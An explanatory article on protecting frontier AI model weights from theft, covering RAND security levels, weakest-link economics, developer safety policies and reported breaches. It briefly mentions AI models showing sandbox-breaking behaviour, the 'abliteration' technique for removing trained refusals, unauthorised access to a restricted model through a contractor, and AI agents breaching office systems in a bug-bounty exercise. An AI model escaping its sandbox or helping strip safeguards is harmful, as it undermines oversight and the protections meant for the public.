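# International security assurances for dangerous AI models: shared risk from the least secure developer

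## What has to be protected, and from whom?

International security assurances for AI models are information and commitments that one state could give another as good grounds to believe that the dangerous models on its territory are safe from theft. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and a copy runs equally well in any country. If a company with poor defences loses a model that can help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, the victims may live on another continent, under a government that had no say in the company's security. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train models at or near the best current level of capability. They include the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

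### The weights

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. The usual reference on protecting them is a 2024 report from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, for which Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed some thirty specialists from government, security firms and AI companies. They concentrated on the weights because the weights contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the money, data and know-how that a rival would need to build an equal model from scratch.

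The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit) and the computing power to run it. RAND treats neither as much of an obstacle. Many employees know the architecture and can remember it when they leave, and a thief might infer it from the weights. The 2024 estimate of the running cost was under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a million dollars would buy at least 200 billion tokens. That estimate probably reflects an efficient data centre, and a thief should expect to pay more. Skill should be added to this list, because frontier models take up terabytes and somebody has to know how to spread one across many specialised chips. An intelligence agency has people who can do this, but a lone amateur probably lacks both the chips and the experience.

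A thief who steals a model's weights can avoid the safeguards that apply to an ordinary customer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. When customers use a model on the developer's computers, the developer also scans requests and answers for signs of misuse with separate programs called classifiers, checks who the customers are, and has staff who can close accounts. These added protections don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the copy, but anyone who has the weights can change them to remove the refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes one way to do this, called "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on a model anyone can take home are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models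 whose makers publish them, but the same is true of a stolen copy on a private machine.

Two products Anthropic released in November 2026 show how much can depend on the protections around a model. Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share an underlying model, and Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If "underlying model" means the same weights, as it seems to, then anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, without whatever restrictions Mythos still carries.

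A developer cannot recall a leaked copy of a model. By 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Capabilities that cross borders

Governments have reason to care about the theft of models with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute seriously to large-scale harm. The theft of a model that could only write advertising copy would concern few people outside the company. The leading developers now publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

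OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for that level, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company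 has broadly deployed.

In early November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* relays the company's claim that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The kernel is the core of an operating system used on servers worldwide. Most of this is OpenAI's own account, with some outside support from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 81 flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with the model as high severity and has begun to release fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training is a useful safeguard while OpenAI runs the model, but much less so if a thief can retrain it.

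The theft of a dangerous model is an international matter because countries use the same software. Linux and popular browsers have the same flaws in Nairobi as in San Francisco, so a stolen model that finds such flaws threatens everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are similar. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's policy, defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-1 covers existing weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes the worry behind CB-2 as a model that could "replace the extremely specialized expertise" a well-resourced team would otherwise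 need. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and its Transparency Hub puts the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 at CB-1 as well.

It can be hard to judge which of the two thresholds a model has reached. In its system card for an earlier pair of models, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A thief would have the model without safeguards, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 in that form could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

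All of these thresholds measure, in some way, how much human expertise the model replaces. As capabilities grow, a thief therefore needs less knowledge of hacking or chemistry to do harm with a stolen model, though running it will still take chips and competent engineers. The companies also write the thresholds and judge whether their own models have crossed them, so a foreign government that relies on the ratings has to trust the companies.

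### Four ways to lose a capability

Guarding the weights stops theft, and theft is only one of four ways in which a capability can leave its developer's control.

- Theft of the weights hands over the whole model, to run and alter out of the developer's sight. The developer may not even know that it has happened.
- Misuse through ordinary access happens when a customer turns the developer's own service to harmful ends. The developer can watch for this and cut the user off, as Anthropic did in the case that CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports.
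- Distillation means training another model on the first one's outputs, which copies some of its abilities without touching the weights. OpenAI says that it is seeing more groups attempt this, according to CNA.
- Deliberate open release means that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. After that, as RAND points out, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

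One objection to spending heavily on security is that distillation and open release can spread a model's capabilities anyway. This objection is strongest when the copied or published model can do the same dangerous things as the guarded one.

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing a model's weights, in nine groups, ranging from exploiting out-of-date software and stolen passwords to bribing employees, tampering with supplies and armed break-ins. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights if a spare copy is on a badly protected machine. Developers also cannot easily lock the weights away, because researchers work on them and a model offered to the public needs its weights online around the clock.

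### The five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND therefore sorts attackers into five classes by resources and ability, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professionals; capable groups that spend only moderate effort on the target |
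| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; operations that top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such states put first |

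Each level includes the protections of the ones below it. The levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND regards insiders as one of the biggest risks to a developer at SL2. RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, but makes the weaker claim that one "could plausibly" say an SL5 system thwarts most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was out of reach, and that it was infeasible to protect any model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. That assessment is two years old, which is a long time in this field, but it was about the kind of broadly deployed model that Astra is.

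The same state can appear in both of the last two rows, because SL4 and SL5 differ in how badly the attacker wants the target and how many people and how much money it will commit. A developer's protection can therefore become inadequate even if its security stays the same, because its newest model has become worth a top-priority operation.

The analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. This gap is a problem for governments that want to compare one another's developers, because the same security measures may give different protection under different governments.

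Each level on RAND's scale is defined by which attackers would fail. RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts think such a system needs at a minimum, but it describes these benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer that has taken every measure on the SL3 list may still be breached by a criminal gang. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Because of this disagreement, a developer's claim to be at SL4 is much less certain than it sounds. The scale also doesn't specify which level a given model needs.

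### Security, assurance and verification

Discussions of this subject often run together three things that can come apart.

A system is secure against a given attacker if that attacker would fail to get the weights if they tried. Nobody, including the developer, observes this directly. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they know about never become public. Having never detected a theft is therefore little evidence that a developer's weights are secure.

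A security assurance is information or a commitment that one party gives another as grounds for confidence that its models are well protected. Assurances vary in strength. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This gives a foreign government some reassurance, because delay costs money and a company that did not care about security would be unlikely to pay for it. But the government cannot tell from the statement which attackers the improved defences would stop.

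Verification means that another party checks whether a commitment is being kept. Without it, even a precise claim is hard to use. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times story, citing two people familiar with the matter, that places both companies at or just below SL3, and notes that Reuters could not independently verify it. Verification is also limited to what was promised. An inspector can confirm that a developer has cut the number of staff with access to the weights as promised, but a thief can still get in through a supplier that no promise covered.

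Checking also requires the developer to show an outsider something about its defences. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a rule that the developer treat details of its weight-security system as sensitive. The more closely a developer follows that rule, the less it can safely show a foreign inspector.

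## When does one developer's weak security endanger everyone else?

A government has reason to ask about a foreign developer's security mainly if a theft there could harm its own country. The case for asking therefore depends on the idea that one poorly protected developer can undo everyone else's precautions. Economists studied that idea long before AI developers had model weights to protect, and their results show fairly precisely when it holds.

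### Three kinds of public good

A public good, such as clean air or a flood defence, benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. The usual worry is free riding, where people leave the work to others and too little gets done. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, objected that economists had traditionally treated the supply of such a good as the sum of individual contributions, when other rules often fit better.

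His example was Anarchia, a round island prone to flooding. The blog post *Flooding and weak link game* (2012) describes a version in which four people own the land and each decides how high to build the dyke on their own stretch. The island stays dry if all four build high, but if one builds low, the whole island floods and the other three have wasted their effort.

Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule, because everyone gets the protection that the smallest contribution provides. He compared it with the ordinary summation rule and with a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the defense of a city. The city's safety may depend on the total work that people put into one wall, on the height of that wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest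 one.

Hirshleifer concluded that the weakest-link rule is the best of the three for cooperation, although it sounds like the worst. Compared with summation, the shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under best-shot. A landowner on Anarchia who skimps on the dyke floods his own house, so he can't rely on his neighbours' work. Under best-shot, everyone can wait for somebody else to build the high wall. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules, and the participants behaved much as the theory predicted.

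In a two-participant model, Varian finds a different problem with the weakest-link rule. Neither participant gains by doing more than the other, so each matches the other's effort up to the most it would want for itself. Any shared level of effort from zero up to a ceiling is therefore stable, meaning that neither participant gains by changing its own effort alone. The participant with less to gain per unit of cost determines the ceiling.

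Varian also shows how far that ceiling can fall below what is best for the group. Suppose everyone values protection equally, but four developers pay 1 for each extra unit and a fifth pays 3, perhaps because its country is poor or it lacks trained staff. The group does best if all five keep improving until one more unit is worth only 1.4 to each, which is the average cost. Left alone, the fifth stops when an extra unit is worth 3, and the others have no reason to go further. A new participant can lower the common level but never raise it, so weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable as they grow.

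### Five developers, one of them careless

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five frontier developers have equally dangerous models. Four are careful, and each has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The fifth is careless and has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of a year with no theft is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 26%.

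The middle column shows how that figure changes as security improves. In the last column, a single attacker replaces the independent thieves. This attacker wants any one of the five models, knows which developer is the least secure, and tries to steal from that developer once a year.

| Change | At least one theft (independent thieves) | Theft (one attacker, softest target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 20% |
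| Halve the risk at the four careful developers | 23% | 20% |
| Make the four careful developers perfectly secure | 20% | 20% |
| Halve the risk at the careless developer | 17% | 10% |
| Bring the careless developer down to 2% | 10% | 2% |

If thieves act independently, halving the careless developer's risk lowers the total risk more than perfect security at the other four would. But the careful developers' efforts also lower the total, so this isn't a pure weakest-link problem. Cutting one percentage point from the careless developer's risk lowers the total by 0.92 of a point, and cutting one from a careful developer's risk lowers it by 0.75. The careless developer matters more mainly because it has 20 points to cut, while each of the others has 2. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) uses the term "weaker link" for such in-between cases, of which Hirshleifer's rule is the extreme.

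In the extreme case, shown in the last column, nothing the four careful developers do makes any difference. Once the careless developer reaches 2%, spending more on its security doesn't help either, because the attacker can target one of the others.

Which column is closer to the truth depends on the attacker. A criminal group that wants a tool for breaking into networks would probably take any model that can do the job, whereas an intelligence service may want one particular company's work. Attackers also can't be sure which developer is weakest, although they can probe their defenses. The real situation probably lies between the two columns, and in both, the careless developer's security is the first to improve.

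When attackers choose their targets, one developer's better security can also raise the risk to others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a burglar who picks at random among five identical houses. If one householder installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the risk to each of the other four rises from 20% to 25%. The householder with the alarm is safe even if the burglar robs a neighbour, which is a good reason to buy one. A state that improves its developers' security gets less protection for its money, because an attacker can steal a model from a developer in another state and use it against the first.

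Still, better security can make attackers give up instead of just moving to another target. Varian also considers a contest in which the chance of a breach depends on the gap between the defender's effort and the attacker's. The attacker gives up if the cost of attacking, relative to the prize, is higher than the defender's cost of protection, relative to what the defender stands to lose. If every developer could reach that point, it would no longer matter much which of them was weakest. That point may be a long way off for the most capable states and the most valuable models.

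### How one state's choice depends on another's

The example gives no reason for the developer's carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal asked why anyone would choose to be careless, using the case of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in, but not from bombs in bags that arrive on connecting flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected the bag.

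Their model also applies to two states that each host a frontier developer. Each state either invests in making its developer secure, at a cost c, or does not. A state that doesn't invest has a probability p of suffering a disaster through its own developer. If the other state doesn't invest, there is a probability q that a disaster spreads from it to the first. A disaster causes a loss L whether it starts at home or abroad, and a second one adds no further loss. Investing eliminates the risk from a state's own developer but doesn't reduce the risk from abroad.

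With invented values of p = 0.1, q = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 8, a state can expect these costs:

| | The other state invests | The other state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This state invests** | 8 | 8 + 30 = 38 |
| **This state does not** | 10 | 10 + 27 = 37 |

The 30 is qL. The 27 is (1 − p)qL, because the disaster from abroad adds to the damage only if the one at home hasn't already happened.

When the other state invests, investing costs 8 and prevents an expected loss of 10, so it is worthwhile. When the other state does not invest, investing raises the total expected cost from 37 to 38, because there is a 30% chance that a disaster from abroad would cause the loss anyway. In general, investing is worthwhile if c is below pL (10 here) when the other state invests, but only if c is below pL(1 − q) (7 here) when it does not.

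When security costs each state 8, it is stable for both to invest and also for neither to invest. Each would be 29 better off if both invested than if neither did, but a state that expects the other to neglect security does better by neglecting its own. Credible assurance can change the outcome by changing that expectation. Once both invest, neither would want to cheat, since skipping the investment would raise its own expected cost from 8 to 10.

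In a related result for the pure weakest-link case, Varian shows that only the best of the stable outcomes remains if one participant moves first and the other can see what it did. By the same reasoning, the first of the two states would invest, and the second would see this and follow. But seeing the investment is difficult, because nobody observes a developer's security directly.

Assurance works like this only over a limited range of costs. At a cost of 12, a state that knows the other has invested is still better off not investing, because its expected loss is then only 10. Yet both states would be better off paying 12 each than losing 37 each when neither invests, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Information about the other side's defences doesn't solve it. The two states would need an agreement with some consequence for breaking it.

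In the example, knowing that the other side has invested changes a state's choice when security costs between 7 and 10, while the dilemma arises at costs from 10 to 37. The widths of these two ranges are always in the ratio of p to 1 − p, so when the direct risk p is small, the range in which reassurance is enough is much narrower than the range in which the dilemma arises. Nobody has published figures showing where real states fall, but it would be rash to assume that states neglect security only because they doubt one another.

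The problem gets harder with more participants. Kunreuther and Heal contrast a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, with a computer virus, which can spread from one unprotected machine to all the others. They call the virus a "public bad". A stolen model is similar because a thief can use one copy against any number of countries. With the same invented numbers and five states, investing is worthwhile for a state if it costs less than 10, provided the other four all invest. That threshold falls to 7 if one of them does not invest, 4.9 if two do not, and about 2.4 if none do.

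With the same figures, a few states could lead the rest to invest in security. Suppose that security costs 4 and no state has it. If two states invest regardless, each of the other three faces at most two insecure neighbours and is better off investing too. At a cost of 6, it takes three states to start this process, and at 8 it takes four. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping when the participants are unequal. *Interdependent Security*, which presents their later general model, calls the smallest group that can tip the rest the "minimum critical coalition" and shows that it is also the cheapest.

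The model overstates the benefit of investing in security because it assumes that a state which pays for security is then perfectly safe from theft at home, which no level on RAND's scale guarantees. It also fits governments better than companies, because much of the harm from a stolen AI model would fall on people unconnected to the developer. Kunreuther and Heal similarly note that a building's owner may ignore the disruption a collapse would cause to others, which is one argument for building codes.

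### Four conditions for a shared danger

Both examples include the assumption that every theft matters abroad. A theft matters abroad only if the weak developer's model is dangerous, the thief can run it, the harm crosses borders, and the capability isn't already available from an easier source.

These conditions can change which developer deserves the most attention, because the one with the worst security may not be the one that endangers other countries most. In the example of the five developers, if there is only a one in ten chance that the careless one's model is dangerous, while the other four models certainly are, the careless developer's chance of losing a dangerous model is 2%, the same as everyone else's. The total is then about 10%. Halving the risk at the four careful developers now reduces the total to 6%, while halving it at the careless one reduces the total only to 9%.

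If a stolen model isn't dangerous, foreign governments can treat the theft as the company's own financial loss. But a developer whose models lag today may train a dangerous one next year with the same poor security.

A thief must be able to run a stolen model to use it, which narrows the list of attackers worth worrying about. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a version of this reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google expects a model at its threshold to give the most help to people with low to medium resources, and thinks they probably can't steal the weights. It therefore recommends only Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

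That reasoning has a gap, because the person who steals a model need not be the one who uses it. A capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and anyone who obtained them would need only the chips and the skill to run them.

Harm crosses borders most easily when countries share a vulnerability, such as a flaw in widely used software or exposure to a contagious disease. If a thief uses a stolen model to manipulate voters in one country's language, other states have little stake in the developer's security. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a stolen cyber model does more harm to states that are slow to install software fixes than to states that are quick. A state that expects to suffer less has less reason to pay for security, and under the weakest-link rule it can limit everyone's security to its own level.

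The last condition fails when a thief could download something just as good. Google accounts for this and may lower its recommended security level for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection. It therefore matters a lot how long a capability stays out of public reach.

### When the best defender matters more than the worst

In some fields, defenders with a strong model can reduce the harm that a stolen one does. If the best-equipped defender finds a flaw in widely used software first, and the software's maker issues a fix, a thief with a similar model has one fewer flaw to use. Mozilla's fixes for the Firefox flaws work this way. Protection then depends less on the developer with the weakest security and more on the most capable defender, which is closer to the best-shot rule.

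Google applies this argument to cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists such attacks, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that security above Level 2+ is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Google published that judgement in April 2026, some months before OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity. The judgement is harder to defend for a model that can break into hardened systems unaided.

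The argument has two weaknesses even for software. First, a fix protects only those who install it, so each country still depends on its own slowest administrators. Second, Hirshleifer found that free riding is worst in the best-shot case. In Varian's version, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others contribute nothing. Everyone else's safety would then depend on that one defender finding the flaws before the thief does and being willing to share what it finds.

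The argument is much harder to make for biology. Google says a leak could be "highly damaging" partly because defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build. A software maker can send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before the public can receive it.

### How the developers use the argument

Two leading developers have included the weakest-link idea in their safety policies. Google states that adopting certain protections would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The highest security level it recommends is SL4, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams working to improve AI, and it adds that the whole field must adopt this level of security.

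Google can also accept a lower level than it recommends if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities. This closely resembles the matching behaviour in Varian's weakest-link game, which is reasonable for each company and stable at any common level, including a low one. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all stay at SL2 without breaking their policies.

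In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, began to separate what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps that division. Its industry-wide recommendations include security roughly in line with SL4 for models at the CB-2 threshold for new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that can automate research in sensitive fields.

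Anthropic writes in that policy that the security a developer needs depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Those who are bound by one would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If so, an agreement between states could both lower the level of security everyone needs and help everyone reach it. That seems optimistic about intelligence services, which have been known to spy on the parties to agreements their own governments signed.

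Anthropic gives several reasons for the change, not all of which come from the weakest-link problem. One is that total risk depends on every developer, so one company's precautions achieve little by themselves. Another is that a company that stops to improve its protections may fall behind its competitors, and then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Third, Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new version that it managed its present protections, called ASL-3, alone and at reasonable cost, but that the higher ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's view that SL5 will probably need help from the national security community.

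Only the first of these reasons is about weak links, and it is easy to overstate. In the example with independent thieves, the careful developers halved their own risk and lowered the total from 26% to 23%, a modest but real reduction. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a developer that is well ahead of the rest. If no one else has the dangerous capability, no other developer can leak it, and the risk depends entirely on the leader's own security. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. If the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

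In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They also argue that if the core problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

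On balance, they still side with Anthropic, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Relying on that clause would have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding little to the risk, even when it was adding a lot. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

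The honesty argument is good when the obstacle is difficulty, since a promise to reach SL5 alone would have had very little value, but it is weaker when the obstacle is other people's behaviour. Williams and Freund observe that under the old policy Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if others fell short, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead. In a game with two stable outcomes, the starting point can decide which one the players reach, so if all companies start low and wait for one another, their protections may stay low for a long time.

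Anthropic has also promised a significant effort to match any competitor whose protections are more effective, provided that it has strong evidence and the cost is comparable. This could start the upward movement that Heal and Kunreuther describe, but only if a competitor improves its protections first and Anthropic can tell. Anthropic warns in the policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether the conditions for its competitor-related commitments apply.

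## How secure are AI developers now, and what do governments require of them?

Outsiders cannot see how well a developer guards its model weights, so governments have to judge from press leaks, what companies admit, and break-ins that become public.

### The two leading American companies

The most specific claim about security at OpenAI and Anthropic remains a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, which reported that both were at or just below SL3. Security at that level would probably stop criminal gangs but not a determined state. Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, could not verify the claims of the paper's two anonymous sources. It is unclear who made the assessments, when, and against which list of measures.

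Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has since researched how these companies protect themselves, gives the two anonymous sources some support. She told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Speaking under her own name adds some credibility, but she may be relying on the same assessments as the anonymous sources.

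Anthropic's own account is better evidence, since companies rarely exaggerate their weaknesses. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. This fits the Financial Times story fairly well, because SL3 is the level at which RAND's scale begins to cover insiders. However, Anthropic wants governments to help with security, which gives it some reason to stress how hard the problem is. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level, but that is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't see inside its competitors.

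It is hard to tell how large a gap "sophisticated insiders" leaves, because the phrase might cover only a handful of senior engineers or also people at other companies, such as the staff of a data centre where the weights are stored. A foreign government reading the admission would want to know whom it covers.

In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is (2026). The gap had nothing to do with the theft of weights, but a company that can miss a fault in a system it runs every day could also be honestly mistaken about its own security.

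Going beyond SL3 would be expensive and would slow the companies down. Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access. According to *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, she thinks the companies hold back because these measures would make it harder to adjust and improve models, and therefore to compete. Other security experts blamed cost and the lack of government involvement.

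Former officials emphasize different remedies. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and that somebody should require them to. If she is right, a legal duty would improve security fairly quickly, but it would not help a company defend against methods that only an intelligence agency knows about.

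There is no consensus that SL3 is too low. A company at SL3 might be adequately protected for much of what it runs today, judging by the security levels that Google and Anthropic recommend in their policies. Those recommendations, however, come from the developers themselves.

AI developers also hold research discoveries worth stealing. Two days before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Its joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break some encryption standards. An adversary that stole such a discovery, or made it independently, could in theory read a great deal of secret Western data. A mathematical discovery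 might fit into a short document, which is much easier to steal than terabytes of weights, but RAND's scale covers only the protection of weights.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This is only mildly reassuring, since a theft can go undetected and a company that notices one may not disclose it.

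People can leak a model without stealing it, so RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks by 2024 is not necessarily a count of thefts. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older Mistral model, which the customer had obtained legitimately. The difference hardly matters to a foreign government, because a leaked copy is as usable as a stolen one.

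Members of the US Congress have written to AI companies about their security, but a single member cannot force a company to answer. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led dozens of members in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies responded, but Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) describes both answers as short of the transparency that the members had asked for. On 30 September, Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wrote to five American firms about attempts to steal their models. A foreign ministry that writes to these companies will probably get no better answers than American legislators have.

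The closest thing to a confirmed case since then happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers but isn't a frontier developer. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 6 October 2026 the company discovered a break-in by a well-known criminal group, which had stolen billing information and digital keys. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines.

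Fireworks at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. According to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company's November update listed incomplete model weights among the things intruders had reached. The Russian business site Инк also lists weights and links them to the second break-in, whereas UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg story, links "partially created" models to the first. Greig mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data".

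The danger to other countries was probably small. Fireworks mainly gives businesses access to open-weight models, so the weights may well have been customers' adaptations of models that were already public. The intruders' access to the weights also doesn't mean they copied anything, and incomplete weights may not run.

The delay in disclosure should worry governments more. According to Инк, Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on the day of the second break-in but made its public statement about the weights sixteen days later. One customer, the software company Notion, first heard of the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that intruders might have reached its customers' data. Meanwhile, an intruder used credentials exposed in the attack to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a programming tool whose maker was another Fireworks customer. If a frontier model were stolen,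 a two-week delay would give the thief a long head start on every state that had not heard about the theft.

### What other incidents show

Several other incidents show weaknesses around the models, although none of them is a known theft of a frontier model's weights.

Security incidents at AI developers repeatedly involve suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a small group of companies because it feared what hackers might do with it. Within weeks it was investigating a report that other people had gained access through a supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. At that stage Anthropic had found no compromise of its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a contractor's employee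 allegedly used legitimate access to reach the model and then let colleagues use it. Information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that worked for AI developers, had helped the group find the model.

The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple jobs such as making websites, to avoid attention. Anthropic could cut the group off because the model was still running on systems the company could control. But a limited release is one of the main protections developers offer for their most dangerous models, and this one apparently failed in its first month. Anthropic confirmed its investigation only the day after Bloomberg reported the group's access, so foreign governments that relied on the limited release may have learned about the problem from the press.

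In October an American start-up called Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's office systems, also through a supplier. Its staff had tried for a few days without success. They then used AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and the agents found a way in through third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws.

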